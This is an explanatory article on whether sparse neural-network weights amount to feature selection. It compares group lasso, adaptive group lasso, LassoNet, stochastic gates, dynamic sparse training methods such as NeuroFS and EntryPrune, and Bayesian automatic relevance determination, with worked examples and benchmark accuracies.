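# Whether sparse weights in neural networks yield interpretable feature selection

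## What sparse weights and feature selection are

An artificial neural network is a mathematical function that turns a list of input numbers into a prediction. The prediction depends on a large set of adjustable numbers called weights, one for each connection inside the network. A network is weight-sparse when most of its weights are exactly zero, so that most of the possible connections have no effect. Engineers are often interested in sparse networks because they use less memory and electricity. Han, Tran and colleagues (2015), in *Learning both Weights and Connections for Efficient Neural Networks*, calculated that a network with a billion connections, run twenty times a second, would draw 12.8 watts for memory access alone, which is far too much for a phone. Statisticians and biologists are interested because sparse networks might also perform feature selection, which means picking out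 the few measured variables that bear on an outcome. If only a few connections survive, the inputs they start from may be the ones that matter. This inference involves several steps, each of which can fail independently.

### The network and its first layer

In a feed-forward network the numbers travel in one direction, from the inputs through one or more hidden layers to the output. Each unit in a hidden layer multiplies every number it receives by a weight, adds up the results together with a constant b, and applies a fixed nonlinear function σ, for instance one that replaces negative sums with zero:

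a = σ(b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ)

The units of the next layer do the same with the values a from the previous layer. Training adjusts the weights in small steps until the outputs are close to the known answers for a set of examples.

An input (also called a feature, covariate or predictor) is one measured variable, such as the brightness of a pixel or the activity of a gene. In the standard design, inputs enter the network only through the first layer, so each first-layer weight multiplies exactly one input. These weights form a matrix with a row for each hidden unit and a column for each input. If every weight in a column is zero, that input cannot affect the network's output.

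Researchers who study pruning, the removal of weights from a network, have long used a small digit-recognition network called LeNet-300-100 as a test case. Its input images are 28 by 28 pixels, so it has 784 inputs. These are followed by a layer of 300 hidden units, a layer of 100, and ten outputs, one per digit. Of its roughly 266,000 weights, 235,200 are in the first layer.

### Why researchers select inputs

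Some of the clearest cases come from spatial transcriptomics. This method measures which genes are active in a cell and records where the cell lies in the tissue. Lu, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *Optimal Gene Panel Selection for Targeted Spatial Transcriptomics Experiments*, note that most techniques that resolve single cells can target only a few hundred genes. Researchers must therefore choose the genes before the experiment begins. Covert, Gala and colleagues (2023), in *Predictive and robust gene selection for spatial transcriptomics*, treat this choice as feature selection. Their program trains a network on cells with genome-wide measurements and gradually switches genes off until a set number remains. Using 64 genes chosen this way, a classifier sorted mouse neurons into 113 types with 74% accuracy. Lu and colleagues place one adjustable weight, called a gate, in front of each gene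 and penalise gates that differ from zero. They used the gates to pick 200 genes from about a thousand.

Cost is not the only reason to seek sparsity. Genomic datasets can hold thousands or millions of variables, and *Interpretable machine learning* (Murdoch, Singh and colleagues, 2019) describes sparsity penalties as a way to reduce them to few enough for statisticians and biologists to discuss and follow up in the laboratory.

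These purposes call for different lists. The designer of a gene panel wants little overlap, because two genes that rise and fall together carry nearly the same information and including both wastes a slot. Someone studying a disease may want to know about both. *Disentangled Feature Importance* (2025) makes this distinction for genetics, separating which gene would improve a prediction beyond all the others from which genes carry any of the signal.

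### More weights than the data can settle

A network is over-parameterised when it has more adjustable weights than the data can determine, so that many different settings fit equally well. *A Dynamical Systems Perspective on the Analysis of Neural Networks* (2025) defines this as having more parameters than the number of training examples multiplied by the number of outputs. For example, a network that reads 5,000 genes into 100 hidden units has 500,000 weights in its first layer alone, while a study of 300 patients with one outcome each supplies 300 numbers to fit. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains that an over-parameterised network may have a high-dimensional set of weight settings with zero training error, and that the setting training reaches can depend on the random starting point.

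More data would not remove all of this freedom. A single weight has no fixed meaning, because some changes to the weights leave the network's function exactly the same. *Consistent Feature Selection for Analytic Deep Neural Networks* (Dinh and Ho, 2020) lists such changes. One can reorder the units of a hidden layer or, with some activation functions, flip the sign of every weight into and out of a unit. If all the weights leaving a unit are zero, the weights entering it can take any value.

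Bayesian methods address the ambiguity by using a probability distribution over weight settings. The researcher chooses an initial distribution, called the prior, before looking at the data. Bayes' theorem then reweights the prior by how well each setting explains the data, which gives the posterior.

### What makes an input relevant

Because the weights are ambiguous, Dinh and Ho define relevance by the function the network computes. Input i is non-significant for a function f if changing it alone never changes the output, meaning that f(x) = f(x′) for every pair of input lists x and x′ that differ only in position i. An input is relevant if at least one such change does change the output. In f(x₁, x₂, x₃) = x₁x₂, the input x₁ has no effect when x₂ is zero, but it is still relevant because it affects the output whenever x₂ is nonzero. The input x₃ never affects the output, so it is non-significant.

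The definition applies to any function, including the two involved in feature selection. These are the fitted network and the true function, which nobody observes and which produced the data together with random noise. The definition gives the inputs that the model uses when applied to the network, and the relevant inputs when applied to the true function. Selection succeeds when the two lists match.

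The first-layer weights relate to this definition in only one direction. If an input's column is all zeros, the network cannot use that input. But a column with nonzero entries does not prove that the network uses the input, since two hidden units might receive x₃ with identical weights and then cancel each other in later layers. Even so, the set of nonzero columns is a more sensible target than the weights in them. *A Nonparametric Statistics Approach to Feature Selection in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) targets exactly this set, while noting that the data do not determine the first-layer matrix itself.

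### Few weights or few inputs

Weight sparsity means that most weights are zero. Input sparsity means that the output depends on only a few of the inputs. In a linear model with one output, the two coincide because each input has a single coefficient, and setting it to zero removes the input. This may be why the terms are so often confused. Lu and colleagues restore this one-to-one arrangement in a neural network by giving each input its own gate. Without such gates, each input has one first-layer weight per hidden unit, and all of these weights must be zero to remove the input.

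If a researcher deletes 95% of the digit network's first-layer weights at random, each of the 784 input pixels keeps 15 of its 300 connections on average. The chance that a given pixel loses all 300 is 0.95 to the power of 300, or about 2 in 10 million, so the pruned network almost certainly still has a connection from every pixel. The table gives the same calculation for other levels of pruning.

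| First-layer weights kept | Average connections per input | Chance that a given input loses all 300 | Inputs expected to drop out, of 784 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8% | 24 | about 1 in 70 billion | practically none |
| 5% | 15 | about 2 in 10 million | practically none |
| 1% | 3 | about 5% | 38 |
| 0.59% | 1.8 | about 17% | 133 |

Now suppose the researcher keeps 39 pixels with all their connections and deletes the rest. That leaves 11,700 weights, almost the same number as before (11,760), so the first layer is again 95% zeros. But this network can use only 39 inputs, whereas the randomly pruned one can use all 784, so the percentage of zeros doesn't show how many inputs a network can use.

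Actual pruning methods choose which weights to delete rather than deleting them at random. Han and colleagues trained the digit network, removed the smallest weights and retrained the rest. They kept 8% of the first layer's weights, and the network's error fell from 1.64% to 1.59%. The surviving connections clustered on the pixels in the middle of the image, where the digits are, and thinned out towards the top and bottom edges. *The Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* (2018) reports a similar imbalance in the same architecture, where a large group of pixels kept many outgoing connections and a smaller group kept few. Such pruning can therefore disconnect some inputs much sooner than the table suggests. *LOss-Based SensiTivity rEgulaRization* (2020) went further and reduced the first layer to 0.59% of its weights, a level at which even random deletion would disconnect about one pixel in six.

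### Three claims

To read a sparse network as a list of the inputs that matter, one has to accept three claims:

- Zero weights remove inputs.
- The inputs that remain are the right ones.
- A person can understand the resulting model.

Papers often claim sparsity, feature selection and interpretability together, though each claim needs its own kind of evidence. *Explainable Bayesian Deep Learning through Input-skip Latent Binary Bayesian Neural Networks* (Høyheim, Skaaret-Lund and colleagues, 2025) reports a digit classifier with 97% accuracy and only 935 weights, states that its method accurately identifies the true covariates, and presents explanations built into the model's design.

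The zeros have removed an input if no chain of surviving connections leads from it to the output, which one can check by tracing the connections forward. Some training methods are designed to remove inputs this way. For example, the group lasso is a penalty that can set all the weights leaving an input to zero together.

Inspecting a sparse network cannot show that its remaining inputs are the right ones, because that depends on the true function. Showing this requires a theorem, or simulated data for which the researcher knows the answer. A plausible picture of the surviving connections is weaker evidence than it seems. *SNIP* (2018) describes a method that prunes before any training, by scoring how strongly the error responds to each connection on a single batch of images. When the batch contained only images of the digit zero, the surviving first-layer connections traced the shape of a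 zero, and the paper concludes that the method prunes the unimportant connections. But some of the resemblance arises because the score of a first-layer connection scales with the value of its pixel. *Pruning Neural Networks at Initialization* (2020) tests more directly whether the positions of the surviving connections matter. In the same digit network, randomly shuffling which connections within each layer had survived this kind of early pruning made no difference to accuracy, except at extreme sparsity, where accuracy was already collapsing. When the pruning came after training, shuffling reduced accuracy at much lower sparsities, so the positions of those surviving connections do carry information, though this does not show that they mark the relevant inputs.

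Murdoch and colleagues, writing mainly about linear models, say that readers can interpret the variables with nonzero weights as meaningfully related to the outcome if there are few enough of them. They add that nobody should interpret the set if small changes to the data change which variables are in it.

Høyheim and colleagues say that reducing the number of weights is imperative for making models more interpretable, and Dinh and Ho call feature selection one of the most important steps towards interpretability. Both positions are reasonable, but neither establishes that a person given the 935 weights could work out the model's answer, a property known as simulatability.

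### Use, prediction and causation

The phrase "the right inputs" is ambiguous, because an input can matter to the model, to the prediction or to the outcome itself. Raskutti, Sankaran and Ye (2026), in *Null importance*, separate these senses by asking what it means for an input to have no importance. In one of their examples, two inputs are always equal, x₁ = x₂, and the outcome equals both. The function ½x₁ + ½x₂ predicts perfectly and uses both inputs, since changing either one alone changes the result. Yet neither input adds any information once the other is known, so a network that used only x₁ or only x₂ would predict just as well.

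*A Unified View of Causal and Non-causal Feature Selection* (2018) uses terms from Kohavi and John (1997) that cover this case. A strongly relevant input carries information about the outcome that no other input supplies. A weakly relevant input is informative but replaceable, as both copies are here. Dinh and Ho rule out perfectly correlated inputs by assuming that the inputs can take every combination of values within some region. This assumption is less reassuring for gene data, where activity levels often move together and near-copies are common.

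A feature's causal effect can also differ from its predictive value. Suppose X causes M and M causes Y, with no other route from X to Y. Intervening on X changes Y, but once M is measured, X adds nothing to the prediction, so a selection method that looks for added information will drop a genuine cause. Conversely, a symptom of the outcome can predict it well without influencing it. *Predicting acute food crises and discovering actionable drivers with causal machine learning* (2026) found a gap between predictive and causal importance in real data. Drought contributed little to the model's predictions, but the estimated causal effect of a drought shock on the probability of a crisis was 4.6 percentage points. *FADO* (2026) distinguishes a predictive ranking, which identifies the features a model uses, from a causal ranking, which identifies the features to intervene on.

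Association and causation agree when an input's values are assigned at random. Raskutti and colleagues show that such an input is unrelated to the outcome exactly when intervening on it has no effect. Experiments that switch off one gene at a time can come close to random assignment, but a gene whose loss alters another gene's activity may still be acting through intermediaries, which makes it a doubtful drug target. Most feature selection uses observational data, which lacks even approximate random assignment. Murdoch and colleagues therefore treat the relationships found this way as suggestions of possible causes, which still need causal analysis and, for full validation, an experiment.

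## Penalties and pruning rules that remove inputs

Pruning rules that score weights individually disconnect an input only if they happen to remove all of its weights. Researchers who want a short list of inputs therefore use methods that act on whole inputs. Some of these methods add a penalty to the training objective that drives all of an input's weights to zero together. Others rank the inputs while a sparse network trains and discard the lowest-ranked ones.

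### The L1 penalty and the group lasso

The loss measures a network's errors on the training examples, and a penalty is an extra term that makes large weights costly. The best-known one, the L1 penalty, comes from a method for linear regression called the lasso. It adds up the absolute values of the weights:

loss + λ Σⱼ Σₖ |wⱼₖ|

Here wⱼₖ is the first-layer weight from input j to hidden unit k, and λ sets the strength of the L1 penalty. This penalty works well for removing inputs from a linear regression. In a network, an input drops out only when all of its first-layer weights reach zero, and *Consistent feature selection for neural networks via Adaptive Group Lasso* (Dinh and Ho, 2020) points out that the L1 penalty does not push those weights to zero together.

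The group lasso penalises the combined size of the weights leaving each input:

loss + λ Σⱼ ‖wⱼ‖, where ‖wⱼ‖ = √(wⱼ₁² + wⱼ₂² + …)

The symbol wⱼ stands for the whole list of first-layer weights of input j, and ‖wⱼ‖ is the norm, or length, of that list.

One way to train with either penalty is to alternate between an ordinary training step on the loss and a step that shrinks the weights. For the L1 penalty, the shrinkage step moves every weight towards zero by a fixed amount t and stops at zero:

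w → sign(w) · max(|w| − t, 0)

The threshold t equals λ times the learning rate, which is the size of a training step. Lemhadri, Ruan and colleagues (2019), in *LassoNet*, derive a general rule that contains the group version as a special case. It multiplies all of an input's weights by the same factor:

wⱼ → max(1 − t/‖wⱼ‖, 0) · wⱼ

If an input has two outgoing weights, 0.3 and 0.4, their norm is √(0.09 + 0.16) = 0.5. A group threshold of 0.2 multiplies both weights by 1 − 0.2/0.5 = 0.6, which gives 0.18 and 0.24. A group threshold of 0.6 exceeds the norm, so both weights become zero and the network can no longer use the input. The L1 penalty instead thresholds each weight separately. A threshold of 0.35 then gives 0 and 0.05, so the network loses one connection but can still use the input through the other.

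The group lasso differs from the L1 penalty in what it compares with the threshold, not simply in how harsh it is, since an entrywise threshold of 0.4 would have removed this input too. The L1 rule keeps an input if its largest single weight exceeds the threshold, while the group rule keeps it if the norm of its weights does. This difference matters more when there are many hidden units. Suppose one pixel in a network with 300 hidden units has a single stray weight of 0.3 and 299 zeros, while another pixel has 300 weights of 0.1. An entrywise threshold of 0.2 keeps the first pixel and removes the second. Their norms are 0.3 and about 1.73, so a group threshold of 0.5 removes the first and keeps the second.

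The group rule also keeps all of a surviving input's connections, because it rescales them instead of deleting some. It therefore removes inputs without making the rest of the network weight-sparse.

The zeros are sometimes approximate. A general-purpose optimiser that minimises the penalised loss without a separate shrinkage step tends to bring weights close to zero but not exactly to it. Dinh and Ho trained their networks with such an optimiser and treated an input as removed when the norm of its weights fell below 0.001.

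### The adaptive group lasso

Using one value of λ for every input creates a conflict. A value large enough to remove the irrelevant inputs also shrinks the weights of the relevant ones, which makes the predictions worse. The adaptive group lasso eases this conflict by fitting the network twice. The first pass uses either no penalty or the ordinary group lasso, and gives each input an initial list of weights ŵⱼ. The second pass trains the network again with a separate penalty for each input:

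loss + ζ Σⱼ ‖wⱼ‖ / ‖ŵⱼ‖^γ

Here ζ is the overall strength and γ is a positive number, which Dinh and Ho set to 2 in their experiments. An input whose first-pass norm was 0.1 then has its penalty multiplied by 100, and one whose norm was 2 has it multiplied by 0.25. An input that the first pass removed gets an infinite penalty and stays out. As the sample size grows, the first-pass norms of irrelevant inputs should approach zero, so their penalties rise without limit while those on relevant inputs stay bounded. Dinh and Ho use this to prove selection consistency for a class of networks with one hidden layer.

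They also tested the method on simulated data, for which they knew the relevant inputs. In the larger experiment, the true function was a network with ten hidden units and five inputs, two of them irrelevant. They generated 100 datasets of 1,000 examples at each of six noise levels, and compared the plain group lasso, the adaptive pass after an unpenalised fit and the adaptive pass after a group lasso fit. All three procedures kept the relevant inputs, but the plain group lasso failed to remove the irrelevant ones when the outcomes contained any noise. The adaptive pass after a group lasso fit did best, although every procedure made more false selections as noise increased.

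The way Dinh and Ho set the penalty may explain part of this failure. They chose the penalty strength λ from four values by cross-validation, picking the value that best predicted examples left out of training. A weak penalty can predict best because it barely shrinks the useful weights, even if it leaves irrelevant inputs in the network. The experiment had five inputs and 1,000 examples, which makes it an easier case than a gene study with thousands of inputs and a few hundred patients.

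### LassoNet and stochastic gates

Another approach gives each input a single controlling number, as the gates in Lu and colleagues' gene-panel method do. LassoNet does this with a skip connection, a direct link from each input to the output that bypasses the hidden layers. The network computes a linear model plus an ordinary feed-forward network g:

f(x) = Σⱼ θⱼxⱼ + g(x)

Training then minimises

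loss + λ Σⱼ |θⱼ|, subject to |wⱼₖ| ≤ M|θⱼ| for every input j and hidden unit k

The L1 penalty applies only to the skip weights θⱼ, one per input. The constraint limits the size of each first-layer weight of input j to at most M times the size of θⱼ, so when θⱼ reaches zero, all the input's first-layer weights must be zero as well. If M is zero, the hidden layers receive no input and the method becomes the ordinary lasso. If M is very large, the constraint has almost no effect. Lemhadri and colleagues use M = 10 as a default.

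LassoNet's shrinkage step partly protects inputs that matter only through the hidden layers, such as x₁ in the product x₁x₂, which can have no linear effect of its own. It does so by adjusting the skip weight θⱼ and the first-layer weights jointly. Suppose an input has a skip weight of 0.01 and first-layer weights of 0.3 and 0.4, with M = 10 and a threshold of 0.2. An ordinary L1 step would set the skip weight to zero. The LassoNet step raises it to about 0.038 and trims the larger first-layer weight to about 0.38, which just satisfies the constraint. An input disappears only when the threshold reaches |θⱼ| + M Σₖ |wⱼₖ|, which here is 0.01 + 10 × 0.7 = 7.01. The decision therefore depends on all of an input's first-layer weights as well as its linear effect.

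LassoNet produces a series of models with progressively fewer inputs. It first trains the full network, then raises the penalty strength λ by a small percentage, continues training from the previous weights, and repeats until no inputs remain. The researcher can then plot accuracy against the number of inputs and choose a point on the curve. On measurements of 77 proteins in mouse brains, for example, accuracy stopped improving at about 35 proteins. Researchers usually fit the ordinary lasso in the opposite direction, from few inputs to many. When Lemhadri and colleagues tried that with LassoNet, training got stuck at solutions that predicted new data poorly.

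They say the whole series takes essentially as much computation as training one model. But Atashgahi, Zhang and colleagues (2023) measured far more in *Supervised Feature Selection with Neuron Evolution in Sparse Neural Networks*. On MNIST, the standard collection of handwritten digits, they counted about 13 times as many arithmetic operations for LassoNet as for training the same type of dense network once.

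Lemhadri and colleagues tested LassoNet on six datasets by selecting 50 inputs and training a new network on those inputs alone. It matched or beat three other selection methods on all six. The loss of accuracy compared with using every input varied widely:

- On smartphone sensor data with 561 inputs, accuracy was 84.9% with 50 inputs and 85.3% with all of them.
- On recordings of spoken letters with 617 inputs, it was 88.5% against 95.3%.
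- On MNIST, which has 784 pixels, it was 87.3% against 92.8%, and another method tied with LassoNet.

In another experiment, Lemhadri and colleagues came closer to testing relevance by adding 13 columns of random noise to a dataset of Boston house prices with 13 inputs. The model with the lowest test error used 13 inputs, 12 of them real. This shows that LassoNet can reject independent noise, but an irrelevant input that is correlated with a relevant one would be harder to reject. Lemhadri and colleagues note that LassoNet doesn't measure the statistical significance of its selections, and they recommend checking them with hypothesis tests or domain knowledge.

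Stochastic gates, which Yamada, Lindenbaum and colleagues introduced in 2020, also control each input with one number. A gate multiplies the input by a random value that is usually near zero or one, and training adjusts the probability that the gate is open. The penalty is meant to limit the number of open gates, so it does not depend on the size of the weights behind them. A gate that settles at zero removes its input. In the experiments in *Unveiling the Power of Sparse Neural Networks for Feature Selection* (Atashgahi, Liu and colleagues, 2024), some gate probabilities became small without reaching zero, so every input still contributed to the output. In that case, the researcher has to choose a cut-off for discarding inputs.

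### Dynamic sparse training

LassoNet and stochastic gates begin with a dense network, which takes a lot of computation when there are tens of thousands of inputs. Dynamic sparse training keeps the network sparse from the start. It begins with a random set of connections and keeps their number fixed. At regular intervals, often after each pass through the data, it drops a fraction of the connections with weights closest to zero and adds the same number elsewhere. Sparse evolutionary training (SET) adds the new connections at random. RigL adds them where the gradient is largest, which is where a small change in the missing weight would alter the loss most.

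The connection budget alone removes few inputs. In the MNIST experiments of Atashgahi and colleagues, the first layer starts with under 7% of its possible connections, but each pixel still has about 68 on average. To select inputs, the researcher therefore needs a score that ranks them and a number K of inputs to keep.

**QuickSelection** introduced the simplest score, called neuron strength. It is the sum of the absolute values of an input's first-layer weights:

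strength of input j = Σₖ |wⱼₖ|

An input with weights of 0.3 and 0.4 has a strength of 0.7. The original version of the method trained a sparse network to reconstruct its inputs from corrupted copies, so it needed no outcome data. Later papers adapted it to networks that predict an outcome.

**NeuroFS** (Atashgahi and colleagues, 2023) applies the cycle of dropping and regrowing to whole inputs. After each pass through the data, it disconnects the inputs with the lowest strength and reconnects some that it had dropped, choosing those whose missing connections have the largest gradients. It drops more inputs than it restores for the first 65% of training, then equal numbers after that. When the goal is to select 50 pixels on MNIST, about 206 remain connected at the end of training. The method keeps the 50 with the greatest strength, so the final selection still comes from a ranking rather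 than from the zero weights.

*EntryPrune* (Zimmer, Okanovic and Hoefler, 2024) addresses what it describes as two weaknesses in this procedure. Inputs that have been in the network longer have had more time to build up large weights, so comparing strengths favours them over inputs that have just returned. EntryPrune instead gives every input a trial of the same length. It sums the gradients of the input's first-layer weights over a fixed number of training steps after the input enters, then takes the size of the total and standardises it against the other inputs in the network at the time. The method stores this entry score, keeps the K inputs with the highest scores and fills the remaining places with a new random draw. On MNIST with K = 50, about 147 candidate pixels are on trial at once, for 100 steps. EntryPrune also makes only the input layer sparse, because current hardware handles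 dense layers efficiently.

The other weakness concerns inputs that matter only in combination. Zimmer and colleagues built a dataset with six inputs that had a linear effect, eight that were noise and six that mattered only through an exclusive-or rule. Under this rule, the outcome depends on whether exactly one of two inputs is switched on, so neither input alone is correlated with it. Immediately after an input entered the network, the gradients of the exclusive-or inputs were no larger than those of noise, so a method that uses these gradients to decide which inputs to restore would treat both kinds alike. When inputs were instead restored at random and tried over many steps, the exclusive-or inputs received the highest entry scores. These inputs are relevant under the definition based on the true function, so the result shows that gradient-based regrowth can miss relevant inputs, though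 only on one artificial dataset.

### From weight strength to neuron attribution

Neuron strength uses only the first layer, so it can overrate an input whose effects later layers ignore or cancel. In their 2024 paper, Atashgahi and colleagues replace strength with neuron attribution, which measures how sensitive the outputs are to each input:

attribution of input j = Σᵢ average over examples of |∂fᵢ(x)/∂xⱼ|

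Here fᵢ is the network's output for class i, and the derivative measures how fast that output changes when input j changes slightly. Since the derivative is computed through every layer, an input whose effects cancel scores zero. Atashgahi and colleagues sum the scores over all of training, which worked better than using only the final network.

*Supervised Feature Selection via Ensemble Gradient Information from Sparse Neural Networks* (Liu, Atashgahi and colleagues, 2024) describes GradEnFS, a method that uses a related score. The score is based on the derivative of the loss rather than of the outputs, and it gives more weight to recent training steps than to early ones. In tests on nine datasets, most with 50 selected inputs, GradEnFS had the highest accuracy on six.

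Atashgahi and colleagues compared attribution with strength on 18 datasets, using each to select 100 inputs from networks trained with SET. Attribution led to higher accuracy on 12 datasets and strength on the other six. Attribution never won by more than about 2.2 percentage points, but it sometimes lost by much more. On Yale, a set of face images, strength reached 74.6% and attribution 65.8%. On Carcinom, a biological dataset with 9,182 inputs, the figures were 89.1% and 83.4%. They conclude that attribution is generally better but that the choice should depend on the data.

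The same paper compares the attribution method with LassoNet, stochastic gates and the ordinary lasso. LassoNet was best on ten of the 18 datasets and attribution on seven. LassoNet did especially well on some of the biological data, such as Lymphoma (4,026 inputs and 96 samples), where it reached 90.0% against 66.0% for attribution. The main argument for the sparse attribution method is that it needs less computation, with on average 88% fewer arithmetic operations than LassoNet. These savings are mostly theoretical for now, because the software simulates sparsity by masking the weights of a dense network.

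### Accuracies on common datasets

Zimmer and colleagues repeated the experimental set-up that Atashgahi and colleagues used for NeuroFS, so five of the methods can be compared. They ran EntryPrune themselves and took the other results from the NeuroFS experiments. The table shows the accuracy of a support vector machine, a standard classifier that is not a neural network, trained on 50 selected inputs.

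| Dataset | Inputs | All inputs | QuickSelection | Stochastic gates | LassoNet | NeuroFS | EntryPrune |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (digits) | 784 | 97.9% | 93.6% | 93.2% | 94.5% | 95.3% | 96.7% |
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | 784 | 88.3% | 80.8% | 82.4% | 82.6% | 83.8% | 86.0% |
| USPS (digits) | 256 | 97.6% | 95.5% | 96.6% | 95.9% | 96.8% | 96.8% |
| COIL-20 (objects) | 1,024 | 100% | 96.5% | 99.3% | 97.2% | 98.8% | 99.6% |
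| ISOLET (spoken letters) | 617 | 96.0% | 89.8% | 85.8% | 84.9% | 92.6% | 93.4% |
| HAR (smartphone sensors) | 561 | 95.1% | 92.0% | 91.2% | 93.7% | 91.5% | 93.7% |

The methods differ most when they select very few inputs. With 25 pixels on MNIST, EntryPrune reached 93.0% accuracy, NeuroFS 87.9% and LassoNet 86.4%. With 100 pixels, all three were between 96.6% and 97.8%. Zimmer and colleagues report that EntryPrune outperformed the other methods on nine of 13 datasets. Its advantage was clearest on datasets with more examples than inputs. On the five datasets with more inputs than examples, including the gene studies, it performed about as well as earlier methods.

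Accuracies are also least precise in the gene studies. In the NeuroFS experiments, the test set for a brain tumour dataset with 49,151 inputs contained 36 samples, and the test set for a prostate cancer dataset contained 21. Misclassifying one more sample lowers the accuracy of a single run by 2.8 percentage points on the tumour data and 4.8 on the prostate data. Averaged over several values of K, NeuroFS scored 80.5% on the tumour data and LassoNet 77.7%, a difference equivalent to one test sample.

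The way a research team configures a rival method can affect results more than the differences between methods do. A support vector machine using 100 MNIST pixels selected by LassoNet reaches 96.6% accuracy in the results that Zimmer and colleagues reproduce, but 86.8% in the 2024 comparison by Atashgahi and colleagues. Since results for the same method on the same images can differ by almost ten points, a lead of one or two points is weak evidence that one selection rule is better than another.

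### Prediction accuracy as a test of selection

Nearly all these results come from selecting K inputs, training a new classifier on them alone and measuring its accuracy on held-out examples. This test suits the design of a gene panel, but it does not show that the selected inputs are the relevant ones.

Neighbouring pixels in a digit image can substitute for each other, so many different sets of 50 pixels allow almost equally good predictions. In 20 runs of EntryPrune on MNIST, the accuracy hardly varied even though the selected sets had few pixels in common. At most one of those sets could contain exactly the relevant inputs, and we can't tell which from the accuracies.

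A survey analysis by Dinh and Ho raises the same difficulty. They applied the adaptive group lasso to data from 170 people in Turkey, who had rated 54 statements about their marriages, to predict which of them were divorced. In 100 runs, the method selected each of five statements more than 75 times and each of the others fewer than 50 times. A network using only those five was right 98.1% of the time, compared with 97.7% for one using all 54. Dinh and Ho reasonably conclude that their procedure can select the most important features for prediction, but this does not show that the other 49 statements are irrelevant to divorce. Many of them overlap, and several describe in slightly different words how well the respondent knows their spouse, so other sets of five might have done as well. The selection also appears to have used all 170 responses, including those that later served as test cases,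 which would make the 98.1% somewhat optimistic.

Fixing K in advance can also force a method to select uninformative inputs. Madelon is an artificial dataset with 500 inputs, of which only 20 are informative according to Liu and colleagues. In the 2024 comparison by Atashgahi and colleagues, every method had to select 100 inputs. At least 80 of each method's selections were therefore uninformative, yet the best accuracy was 84.4%. Accuracy can remain high despite many false selections if the classifier can tolerate them.

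Artificial data allow a more direct test, because researchers can count how many informative inputs a method finds. Liu and colleagues generated datasets with 2,000 examples and 500 inputs, varied the number of informative inputs, and had each method select that many. GradEnFS found the largest share in every case. When only ten inputs were informative, the methods based on sparse networks clearly beat those based on dense ones, but their success rate fell as the number of informative inputs rose. Liu and colleagues credit sparsity with filtering out noise.

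The experiment by Liu and colleagues does not isolate the effect of sparsity, however, because the dense methods also used different selection rules. Atashgahi and colleagues applied the same score to dense and sparse networks, and the dense networks did better on Madelon. Inputs selected by neuron strength gave 84.4% accuracy when taken from a dense network and 78.4% when taken from a network trained with SET. Inputs selected by attribution gave 81.5% and 76.6%. These figures measure prediction accuracy, not the number of informative inputs selected, so they do not refute Liu and colleagues, but they make it doubtful that sparse weights themselves protect against noise.

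Atashgahi and colleagues also tested the methods on data with 200 inputs, 100 of which were known to be informative. The methods generally found more of the informative inputs when given more examples. LassoNet and stochastic gates did best with 500 and 1,000 examples, but neuron strength had caught up with LassoNet by 10,000. Neuron strength found more of the informative inputs than attribution did with both 1,000 and 10,000 examples, although attribution had given more accurate predictions on 12 of the 18 benchmark datasets.

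## Bayesian priors that switch off inputs and weights

The penalties that remove inputs have a Bayesian counterpart. Suppose a researcher assumes, before seeing any data, that every weight comes from a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution centred on zero. With this prior, the most probable weights given the data are those that minimise the loss plus a penalty on the squared weights, and a narrower prior means a stronger penalty. Working with the prior helps feature selection because the data can set a separate penalty strength for each input, which would be impractical by cross-validation with hundreds of inputs. Some priors also give a probability that each weight or input belongs in the model, whereas a penalty gives only a list of those selected.

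### One prior scale for each input

David MacKay and Radford Neal developed automatic relevance determination (ARD) for neural networks in the early 1990s. In *Bayesian Non-Linear Modeling for the Prediction Competition*, MacKay points out that any finite dataset contains chance correlations between the outcome and irrelevant inputs. A network with one overall penalty therefore gives these inputs nonzero weights, which makes its predictions worse, especially when there are many inputs and few examples.

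ARD gives each input a prior variance of its own:

wⱼₖ ~ N(0, vⱼ) for every hidden unit k

All the first-layer weights leaving input j share the variance vⱼ. If vⱼ is tiny, the prior keeps them all close to zero, and the input has almost no influence on the output. The group lasso groups the weights in the same way but applies the same penalty strength to every input.

The usual way to choose the variances is to maximise the marginal likelihood, which MacKay calls the evidence. This is the probability of the observed outcomes after averaging over all the weight settings that the prior allows:

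p(data | v) = ∫ p(data | w) p(w | v) dw

A large variance spreads the prior over many different functions. Most of them fit the data badly, so their average fit is low unless the input improves it enough to compensate. *A Practical Bayesian Framework for Backpropagation Networks* (MacKay, 1992) describes this effect as an automatic Occam's razor because it penalises networks that are too flexible.

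A model with a single weight shows the trade-off. Suppose the data alone would give the estimate ŵ, with a standard error of s. After averaging over the prior, the estimate has a Gaussian distribution with variance v + s². Apart from a constant, the log marginal likelihood is therefore

−½ log(v + s²) − ½ ŵ²/(v + s²)

The logarithm lowers the total as v grows, which penalizes a more flexible prior. The fraction raises the total, because a wider prior makes a large estimate less surprising. The total is greatest at v = ŵ² − s², or at v = 0 if that is negative. An estimate of 0.3 with a standard error of 0.1 gives a prior variance of 0.08, which shrinks the weight only slightly, to about 0.27. An estimate of 0.08 with the same standard error gives a prior variance of zero, which removes the weight.

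In a network the integral has no exact solution. MacKay approximates the posterior with a Gaussian around the trained weights and alternates between training the weights and updating the variances. The update is

vⱼ = (Σₖ wⱼₖ²) / dⱼ

where dⱼ is the effective number of input j's weights that the data, rather than the prior, determine. For an unhelpful input, training shrinks the weights, the smaller weights lower the variance, and the lower variance shrinks the weights further in the next round.

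Neal, in *Bayesian Learning for Neural Networks*, gave the variances priors of their own. Instead of maximising, he used Markov chain Monte Carlo to draw many settings of the weights and variances from the posterior. Beam, Motsinger-Reif and Doyle (2014), in *Bayesian Neural Networks for Genetic Association Studies of Complex Disease*, applied this method to genetic markers. In each cycle, their program draws a new variance for every marker, based on the marker's current squared weights, and then updates the weights. If a marker does not help to separate patients from healthy people, the posterior for its variance concentrates on small values. The network can also represent markers that act in combination, so the researchers need not test each of the nearly half a million pairs among 1,000 markers.

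### The 1993 energy-prediction competition

ARD became known through a forecasting competition that the American Society of Heating, Refrigerating and Air-Conditioning Engineers ran from December 1992 to April 1993. It had roughly 150 entrants, according to *Sparsity by Default*, a survey of ARD (Cai, 2026). In one part, entrants received four months of hourly weather and energy measurements for a building and had to predict its use of electricity, cooling water and heating water over the next 54 days. In the other, they had to use four fixed sensors to predict the output of a solar sensor that turned to follow the sun.

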